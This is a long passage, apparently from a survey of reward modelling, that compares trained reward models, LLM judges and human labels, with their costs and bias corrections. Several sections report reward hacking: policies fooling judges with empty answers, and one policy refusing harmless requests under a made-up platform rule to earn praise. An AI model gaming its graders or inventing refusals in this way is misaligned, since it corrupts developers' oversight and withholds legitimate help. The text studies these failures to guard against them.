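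Reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and so did DPO. Best-of-n sampling raised it from 20% to 60% when the reward model chose among 16 responses. The researchers found similar effects with nine other biases, including brand promotion, political propaganda and self-preservation. When they made the biased and unbiased responses equally good, the bias did not grow.

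Human labels would not have prevented this. In a survey that followed the same procedure, people also preferred the better responses, so in 36% of pairs only the preferred response had the keyword, while in 1.3% only the rejected one did. Best-of-n sampling also amplified the bias about as much as before when only 5% of the pairs had it and the rest came from ordinary human comparisons.

The usual remedies reduced the bias only by giving up some of the quality. With relabelling, the keyword spread much more slowly by the fifth round, but the responses also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to resist exploitation:

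| Reward model | Highest share of responses with the keyword | Wins against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |

A reward model can't distinguish the keyword from quality if the two go together in almost every pair in its data. Developers could add pairs that differ only in the unwanted feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and vagueness, but they would first have to suspect that the feature was a problem. Hahm and colleagues built the correlation into their policy and leave open whether such a strong correlation arises in ordinary training. Length is a milder, more common example, since it often correlates with quality.

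### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

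average score − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose one of five reward models adds 5 for padding and the others add nothing. The padded answer from the worked case then gets one score of 5.5 and four of 0.5. The average is 1.5, so the policy would pad as much as it did before. The lowest score is 0.5, and the variance is 4, so the last method gives −0.5 with λ at 0.5. Both of these results correctly put the padded answer below the plain one.

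Coste and colleagues measured quality with a gold model and reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 75% with the reversed labels and about 30% when all the labels were correct. With the reversed labels, averaging alone still led to overoptimisation, while the two more cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

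An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five reward models add 1 for padding, their scores agree and the padded answer keeps its score of 1.5. This is a particular concern with AI feedback, because five reward models trained on one AI labeller's choices are all likely to learn that labeller's biases. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so their experiment did not test the effect of shared biases.

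Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with scores from a gold model. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses chosen to cause disagreement. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add noise through most of training and help mainly once the policy produces responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

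### Training on the reward model's mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to find and repair mistakes. In their method, Adv-RM, they trained a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scored high and another scored very low. They paired each response that achieved this with an ordinary one, automatically labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found weaknesses.

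The search showed that leading reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with nonsense in the middle. Human raters agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the reward model, so the labels are usually right. When the researchers trained policies against the repaired reward models, quality stayed above its starting level for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. Peak quality improved only a little, and the whole process took three times as much computing. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar.

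*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's mistakes without a second reward model. It starts from a policy trained to write preferred responses and builds each response a word at a time. At each step it chooses, from the policy's most probable words, one that lowers the reward, with an adjustment that keeps the text readable. The result should be a good response with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed labels, is used in the same way to produce bad responses with high scores. REFORM keeps a response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair, then adds it to the training data with the correct label.

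Pathmanathan and Huang made variants of only 5% of the original pairs, which enlarged the two datasets they tested by about 10%. They rewrote test responses to be wordier, to repeat or capitalise harmful words, or to misspell them. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. They had to retrain the reward model from scratch, because training the existing one further on the new examples reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

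REFORM collects examples of failure without explaining them, and Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it finds every kind. Both methods also rely on another model to recognise a bad response. Adv-RM misses any error that its two reward models share. REFORM uses policies trained on the original preferences to define a good response, so if those preferences favour padding, its "good" responses will be padded too, and it will not detect the reward model's bias towards padding.

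## Why train a classifier instead of asking the judge directly?

In direct judging, a language model scores the policy's responses itself, so the developer avoids the work of repairing and retraining a reward model. The judge does not go stale, and the developer can change what it rewards by editing its prompt.

A reward model is faster, cheaper and more consistent than a judge that writes explanations, though a policy can learn to exploit either one. The reward model reads a response once and outputs a number, whereas the judge has to generate an explanation one token at a time for every response in the run. The reward model also gives the same response the same score every time. A judge that samples its reasoning may rate a response 6 on one try and 8 on the next, which adds noise to the reward unless the developer pays for several tries and averages them.

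### The same model used both ways

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. For direct judging, they asked PaLM 2 Extra-Small to rate each summary from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the most probable rating, they read off the probability P(i) of every rating i and used the weighted average:

s(x, y) = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

They then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. Suppose the judge gives one summary a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another summary 90% and 10%. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1, so the policy can still learn which summary the judge prefers.

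For the other approach, the same PaLM 2 model labelled preference pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. People then compared the summaries:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging v. baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Reward model v. baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct judging v. reward model | 60% | 56% |

Lee and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. Training a reward model on the judge's labels may lose some of the judge's knowledge, and the reward model may become less accurate as the policy's outputs grow less like the data it was trained on.

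Both runs used the same starting policy and the same size of labelling model, but they gave the model different tasks. The direct judge rated one summary at a time, without explaining its rating. The labeller explained its view of two summaries and then chose between them, a task in which this model had a strong position bias. Rating one summary at a time avoids that bias, so some of the gain may come from the easier task rather than from removing the reward model. Training a reward model on the 1–10 ratings would have separated the two explanations.

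Direct judging also worked for helpful dialogue, where people preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. The judge was the same model the policy started from, so the policy improved without a stronger model.

Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the direct judge to save computing. A developer on a budget often has to choose between using a small judge directly and training a reward model on a large judge's labels. In these experiments, the policy trained on the largest model's labels beat the baseline 71% of the time, slightly less often than the policy trained with the small direct judge, but nobody compared the two policies with each other.

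### The cost of a million scores

Suppose a run needs a million scores, and that for each one the judge reads 1,000 tokens: 700 for the prompt and response and 300 for its instructions. Assume round prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written for a small model, and $2 and $10 for a strong one. For the length of the reasoning, Liu and colleagues provide measured averages from judges that they trained to reason with low, medium and high effort:

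| Judge's reasoning | Tokens written per score | Small model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $100 | $2,010 |
| Low effort | 43 | $117 | $2,430 |
| Medium effort | 200 | $180 | $4,000 |
| High effort | 982 | $493 | $11,800 |

Training a reward model on the strong model's labels costs less than asking the strong model directly once there are more than roughly 120,000 responses to score, and much less for a million. If the strong model labels 50,000 pairs with high effort, reading each pair in both orders at 1,500 tokens per reading, the labels cost about $1,280. At $2 an hour, training might cost $160 for 80 hours of processor time, roughly what Liu and colleagues needed for one pass over their data. The reward model needs no instructions, so scoring a million responses costs $70 at the small model's price, which brings the total to about $1,500.

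Training a reward model saves no money compared with using the small judge, which costs $493 even at high effort. On these assumptions, a developer trains a reward model to get judgements close to the strong model's at a small model's price. If a small judge is good enough, or the run is short, asking the judge directly is simpler and cheaper.

The case for a reward model is stronger for large runs. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a four-week run for a model called Beam that used more than 100 million responses. Scoring 100 million responses with the strong judge at high effort would cost about $1.2 million. Using a reward model would cost about $21,000, even if the developer relabelled the data and retrained the model ten times to keep it up to date.

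Token prices leave out the time the policy spends waiting. Liu and colleagues reserved 32 processors for their reasoning judges, as many as for training the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. At $2 an hour for each processor, the judges' processors would cost about $7,700. That is far more than the small model's price in the table, probably in part because reserved processors are idle for some of the run. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes training a model for agent tasks, calls computing such rewards a primary bottleneck.

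Judges that compare responses need even more compute. Rating eight responses to one prompt takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28. When Liu and colleagues switched from ratings to comparisons, training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

### Training the judge to reason

Developers can also train the judge itself. A generative reward model is a language model trained to give its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasoning. It takes as much compute to run as any other judge of its size, but it can learn from preference data as a classifier does.

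In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own reasoning. The model read preference pairs with known labels, reasoned about each pair and chose one response. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on reasoning that led to the right choice. In another, they paired such reasoning with reasoning that led to the wrong choice, and used DPO to make the first kind more probable.

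Fine-tuning improved the judge only when it included failures as well as successful reasoning. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the untrained judge agreed with the labels 67.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on successful reasoning alone left agreement at 67.4%, while adding failures raised it to 73.9%, about the same as an ordinary reward model.

Mahan and colleagues report that trained classifiers outperformed untrained judges on familiar tasks by 9% to 36% in relative terms. The gap was about 6 percentage points on UltraFeedback and about 25 on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so the classifier's lead there shows that it had learned GPT-4's preferences, which people may not share.

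On unfamiliar tasks the order changed. These are the results after training on UltraInteract:

| Model | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | Reasoning pairs from RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | About 94% | Below 50% |
| Judge trained on its own reasoning | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The ordinary reward model worked only on UltraInteract and did worse than chance on reasoning problems from elsewhere. The trained judge kept most of its accuracy on those problems. On the rest of RewardBench, which covers chat and safety, the untrained judge did best with 78.0%, and the trained judge scored 75.0%.

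The source of the reasoning also mattered. When Mahan and colleagues gave a model the right answer and asked it to write a justification, judges trained on those justifications did well on pairs like those in their training data but worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. All the judges in these comparisons used voting over 32 samples. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench, but it required generating 32 times as much text, which few developers could do for every response in a training run.

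Since 2025, researchers have mostly trained such judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding a judge when its verdict matches the label. *ReasonGRM* (2025) adds two steps before this stage. A first version of the judge writes many lines of reasoning, and the researchers fine-tune on the best of them. Small specialised judges still trail large general models. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), a 16-billion-parameter judge from DeepSeek averaged 65.2 on five benchmarks, against 86.4 for the company's much larger general model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

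### Does reasoning make a better reward?

Liu and colleagues' judges were more accurate when they reasoned more. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, whose grades they had been trained on, rose from 0.80 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at medium and 0.89 at high. Policies trained with the high-effort judge also received the best grades from gpt-oss-120b, although the strongest of them did so by misleading it.

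In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a more accurate judge can be less useful. They trained judges of five sizes to match a 32-billion-parameter model's choices between short stories. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. The judges then compared pairs of new stories from a policy throughout its training, and the 32-billion-parameter model rated the results.

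The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end.

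The two studies may agree more than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges worked well only after being trained to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Those trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone led to the same overoptimisation as judges that answered without reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues trained all their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. Raychev and colleagues' result also depends on the model that did the rating. Like the judges that came out ahead, this model had supervised training and answered without reasoning first, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A smaller follow-up with a different rating model was inconclusive.

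### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges give full marks to responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question and a reference answer, and only had to check whether the policy's response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" and no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

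The researchers then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages, on five sets of questions. The table gives the share that each judge accepted, and the highest share for any one response on any one set:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
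| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 synthetic failures added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To make the synthetic failures, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions and kept only the first sentence of each. That sentence usually restates the task, so they labelled it wrong without anyone reading it. None of the ten test responses appeared in this data. The repaired judge agreed with people about as often as before (0.90 compared with 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the problem, and the synthetic failures removed most of the rest.

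Reasoning was not a reliable defence. Asking the judge to reason and taking a vote over five tries lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference answer, worked better in mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, it cut the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to grade the answers.

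Newer judges can be much harder to fool. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer on seven open judges, and the newest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially one of them. They also asked which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their prediction uses a quantity that they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

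In a run with 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded an average of 2.3 times per step. A trick that appears in 3% of responses and works 60% of the time is rewarded 4.6 times, so the policy should learn the more common trick first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the other one.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only response that earns any reward. A more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The policy exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in one.

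Lyu and colleagues had to add the tricks to the policy's earlier training because the original policy almost never used them. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 groups. Many flaws in a judge may therefore never matter. A developer can estimate the risk before training by sampling the policy's responses and testing the judge, but only for tricks the developer already knows to look for. The policy that misled Liu and colleagues' judges invented its own trick. It refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, cited a made-up platform rule against them, and added a note praising the refusal.

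### What laboratories use now

According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models to grade answers that a program can't check. Developers often need neither a judge nor a reward model where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

DeepSeek has used both direct judgments from a model and trained reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how, in 2024, the company had that model judge its own answers to open-ended questions, with voting. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, the company used rules for reasoning tasks and trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. In April 2025, DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* reported that generative reward models were still too inefficient for large-scale use during reinforcement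 learning. The company seems to have overcome this by 2026, as Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, describes DeepSeek-V4 as using a generative reward model in place of ordinary ones for tasks that are hard to verify.

Other developers also combine methods. The online retailer Shopee trained an 8-billion-parameter judge for its Compass model (*Each Prompt Matters*, 2025). If a reference answer is available, the policy earns 1 when the judge rates its response at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. *AgentOmnia* describes a system that sends each response to a rule, a judge with a rubric, or both, and uses a judge if a rule fails to run. NVIDIA still used an ordinary reward model for Nemotron-Cascade in late 2025.

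The choice may make little difference on a narrow task. *SHE* (2025) compares the options for judging whether products match a shopper's search. The system's F1 score was 77.04 with neither kind of reward model, 77.31 with an ordinary one and 77.66 with a generative one. The developers also valued the generative model's written reasons, because they could not tell why the ordinary one gave a particular score.

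Much less is clear about the leading closed models. OpenAI has explained how it added rule-based scores to a trained reward model, but that account dates from 2024. Lambert describes the field as a whole and does not say which companies use which kind of reward, or for what share of their training. Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal how it was trained either. NVIDIA distributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a page of technical details that lists the methods for both collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed".

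## What are human labels still needed for?

A company that uses a model to label most of its preference pairs may still pay people to look at a few thousand. It can have them set the criteria that the labelling model applies, label pairs as extra training data or as examples for the labelling model, or check a sample of the model's labels to find out how often they are wrong and in which direction.

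### How much is human data worth?

According to Lambert, companies often see human preference data as "a substantial moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The public evidence is mainly that they keep buying it. NVIDIA, for example, has trained several Nemotron models on a mix of human preferences from the data company Scale AI and feedback from language models. Such purchases show that companies value the data, but not how much it improves their models. Lambert adds that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a finished product or a model's personality.

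The opposing view is that model labels now suffice for most tasks. The best evidence for it is Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which human and AI labels produced equally good policies for summaries and helpful dialogue. In mathematics and coding, models may even label better than people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) concluded this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* after about nine months of labelling, because their annotators could not be experts in every kind of problem. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human data as a project grows.

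A different argument is that people must keep the final say on values, because a model lacks the authority that Coyne says a representative group of people may have. To keep that say, people have to write the principles and also check how the labelling model applies them, because models can apply the same constitution differently, as they did with sycophancy in Gaebler and colleagues' tests.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

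Lambert describes research in which the best results came when people labeled the difficult pairs and a model labeled the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find the labeling model's mistakes without asking people about every pair.

A language model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores both responses in each pair, and the researchers subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. A large gap means the label fits the general pattern of the labels, while a small or negative gap means it doesn't.

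The researchers sort the pairs by gap and look for the point where the curve bends sharply. Suppose it bends at a gap of 2. Pairs above 2 are likely to have correct labels. Pairs below −2 contradict the pattern so strongly that the researchers reverse their labels without human review. People start labelling at −2, where mistakes should be most common among the remaining pairs. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeat the process.

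This method matched the accuracy of full human labelling on Anthropic's dialogue data and summaries of Reddit posts after people had labelled only 6% to 7% of the pairs. At a dollar per human label, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost $6,000 to $7,000 for the human labels and less than $1,000 for the AI labels, compared with $100,000 for full human labelling. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data also did better than those trained on the full set of human labels.

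This routing can miss the labeller's consistent errors because the reward model learns them too. If the labeller always favours longer answers, a pair that it mislabels for that reason will have a large gap and never reach a person. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the most confident labels, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. This check would reveal a labeller that had misunderstood the task, but a bias that affects one label in 50 would appear only about twice.

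### Using a small human set to guide a large one

Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide the labelling model. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs included prompts or responses written by models. They report that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. At the team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week, the number checked was probably closer to 100,000.

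The first stage had eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. People checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human ones.
3. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly.
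4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as worked examples.

The number of pairs retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the researchers retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so they retrieved three pairs when p was 0.7 and one when it was 0.95.

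The second stage involved no people. The researchers trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs, then used it with the best reward model from the first stage and the language models to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

To measure the effect of human guidance, they repeated the first stage without it. These are the reward models' average benchmark scores after eight rounds, using an earlier and smaller version of the data:

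| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Labels filtered and corrected without human guidance | 74.5 |
| Labels filtered and corrected with human guidance | 83.0 |

The benefit depended on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, some annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. Their quick judgements, the cheapest kind to buy, improved the reward model by only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the sets of pairs they labelled. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points when they also had search engines, language models and detailed instructions.

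The better data also improved policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat tests after reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 with the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter one.

These results may overstate how much human guidance a current labelling model needs. Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 for large-scale labelling. When they combined all their labelling models into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model. They had added several of the strongest models in that group only in the final stage of the project. A team that used such models from the start might get better results without human guidance than those in the table.

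### Adding written critiques to human pairs

A human label records which response was better but not why. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each response. They then trained the reward model on human labels as usual, but included the critique in its input along with the prompt and response.

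Ye and colleagues estimated that one pair with high-quality critiques could be worth about 40 plain pairs. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo beat one trained on 200,000 plain pairs. With critiques from Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 plain ones, or 18 each. With critiques from two weaker models, each pair was worth about 12 plain ones.

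The figure of 40 applies to a narrow case. The reward model that achieved it chose the better response in 85% of reasoning pairs but only 38% of ordinary chat pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers started from a model already trained on a large amount of preference data, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques made little difference overall, and critiques from the other five models reduced accuracy. The researchers also did not train any policies. In reinforcement learning, a model would have to write a critique of every response before the reward model could score it, so the developer would need fewer human labels but scoring would be much slower.

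A later method, Critic-RM, needs no stronger model to write the critiques. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B write ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair only if the response labelled as better in the preference data had the higher average score, then selected or summarised the critiques. They trained the same model first to write critiques and then to score responses. Critic-RM scored as high as 90.5 on RewardBench with a single critique per response, compared with 86.4 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. It beat the ordinary reward model even with a tenth of the labelled data.

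Human labels are used here to check the critiques, but the filter removes every pair where the model's scores contradict the label. Some of those labels are probably mistakes. Others may reflect preferences the model has not learned, and these labels are the hardest to replace. Yu and colleagues found that training without the filter worked worse, especially on difficult chat comparisons, so on their benchmark the gain from removing bad pairs outweighed the loss of good ones.

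### Correcting the bias in AI labels

A small set of human labels can also be used to estimate the labelling model's bias and subtract it. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to an old one's. A model labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the new policy in 62% of them. For another 500 pairs of the same kind, the developer collects labels from both the model and people. The model prefers the new policy in 62% of these, and people prefer it in 55%. The model overstates the preference by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is

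62% − (62% − 55%) = 55%.

Simply pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human ones would give 61.7%, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones.

The variance of the corrected estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is approximately

a(1 − a) / N + (d − b²) / n.

Here a is the model's 62%, N is the 10,000 AI labels, n is the 500 pairs with both labels, b is the bias of 0.07, and d is the share of those 500 pairs on which the model and people disagree. If d is 25%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00049, so about 95% of the variance comes from the 500 pairs. These are the 95% margins of error:

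| Labels | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 62% | ±1.0 |
| 500 human labels alone | 55% | ±4.4 |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement | 55% | ±4.4 |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement, a million AI labels | 55% | ±4.3 |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement, 2,000 pairs with both labels | 55% | ±2.4 |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 55% | ±2.9 |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error but is wrong. If the model disagrees with people 25% of the time, adding its 10,000 labels makes the corrected estimate no more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. If it disagrees 10% of the time, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 1,160 human labels.

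Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied this idea, which has a long history in survey statistics, to training. In one of their methods, a policy learns through DPO from a large AI-labelled set and a small human-labelled one. The model also labels the human set, and the corrected loss is

average loss with AI labels on the large set − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the small set.

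The weight w is needed because the two sets may contain responses from different generators. It is the probability of a pair of responses under the large set's generator, divided by the pair's probability under the small set's generator. If each response is twice as likely under the large set's generator as under the small set's, w is 4. The same correction would work for a reward model's loss, although Xia and colleagues tested it only on policies.

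The method assumes that both sets have the same mix of prompts, that the human set covers the kinds of responses in the AI set, and that the weights are not too extreme. It also assumes that the human labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, Xia and colleagues proved a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the ideal one. The part of the limit that depends on the human set grows with the rate of disagreement and shrinks as people label more pairs, as in the example with 500 pairs.

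They tested the method on three tasks, with a different bias deliberately built into the judge for each. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time, and 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table gives the policies' win rates:

| Task | Judge's bias | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Favours the first response | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
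| Summaries | Favours longer text | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours text it finds probable | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on target labels alone. On summaries, the corrected method did about as well with 10% target labels as uncorrected mixing did with 30%. But no people labelled or graded anything in these tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for them on summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier on film reviews. When a GPT-6 model graded the policies instead, the gain was 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, the latter within the margin of error. The method still needs a test with human labels and a judge's natural biases.

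The doubtful pairs that a developer sends to people are not a representative sample, so they can't be used for this correction without adjustment. If a model mislabels 10% of all pairs but half of the doubtful ones, an estimate based only on the doubtful pairs would put its error rate at 50%. A developer who uses routing should therefore also have people label some pairs chosen at random.

### Which jobs have models taken over?

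Models now do most of the labelling, a shift that began with Constitutional AI's harmlessness labels. In Liu and colleagues' project, people checked at most about 1% of the pairs. Human labels are most useful for guiding or correcting the AI labels, since adding them to a large AI-labelled set changes little.

Developers still choose the broad principles for judging responses, but models now often write the detailed rules. For Skywork-Reward-V2, language models wrote a guideline for judging each pair of responses, and human reviewers gave a sample of 500 guidelines an average rating of 4.03 out of 5. Annotators had to follow these guidelines instead of their own preferences, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may leave out minority views. The team also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators could not decide. This makes the labels more consistent,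 but it directs human effort away from disputed questions, which people have the strongest claim to decide.

Models have taken over auditing less than the other jobs human labellers do. A model can check millions of labels, but it may share the labeller's bias. Only human readers noticed the responses that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

A human audit can be small if the bias is common. In the example with 500 pairs, the estimated bias of 7 points has a margin of error of about 4, so the audit would detect it. At Lambert's prices, those labels would cost roughly $500 to $5,000. A bias that affects only 1% of pairs would appear in about five of the 500, too few to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Finding it would take a separate test aimed at the feature that triggers it.
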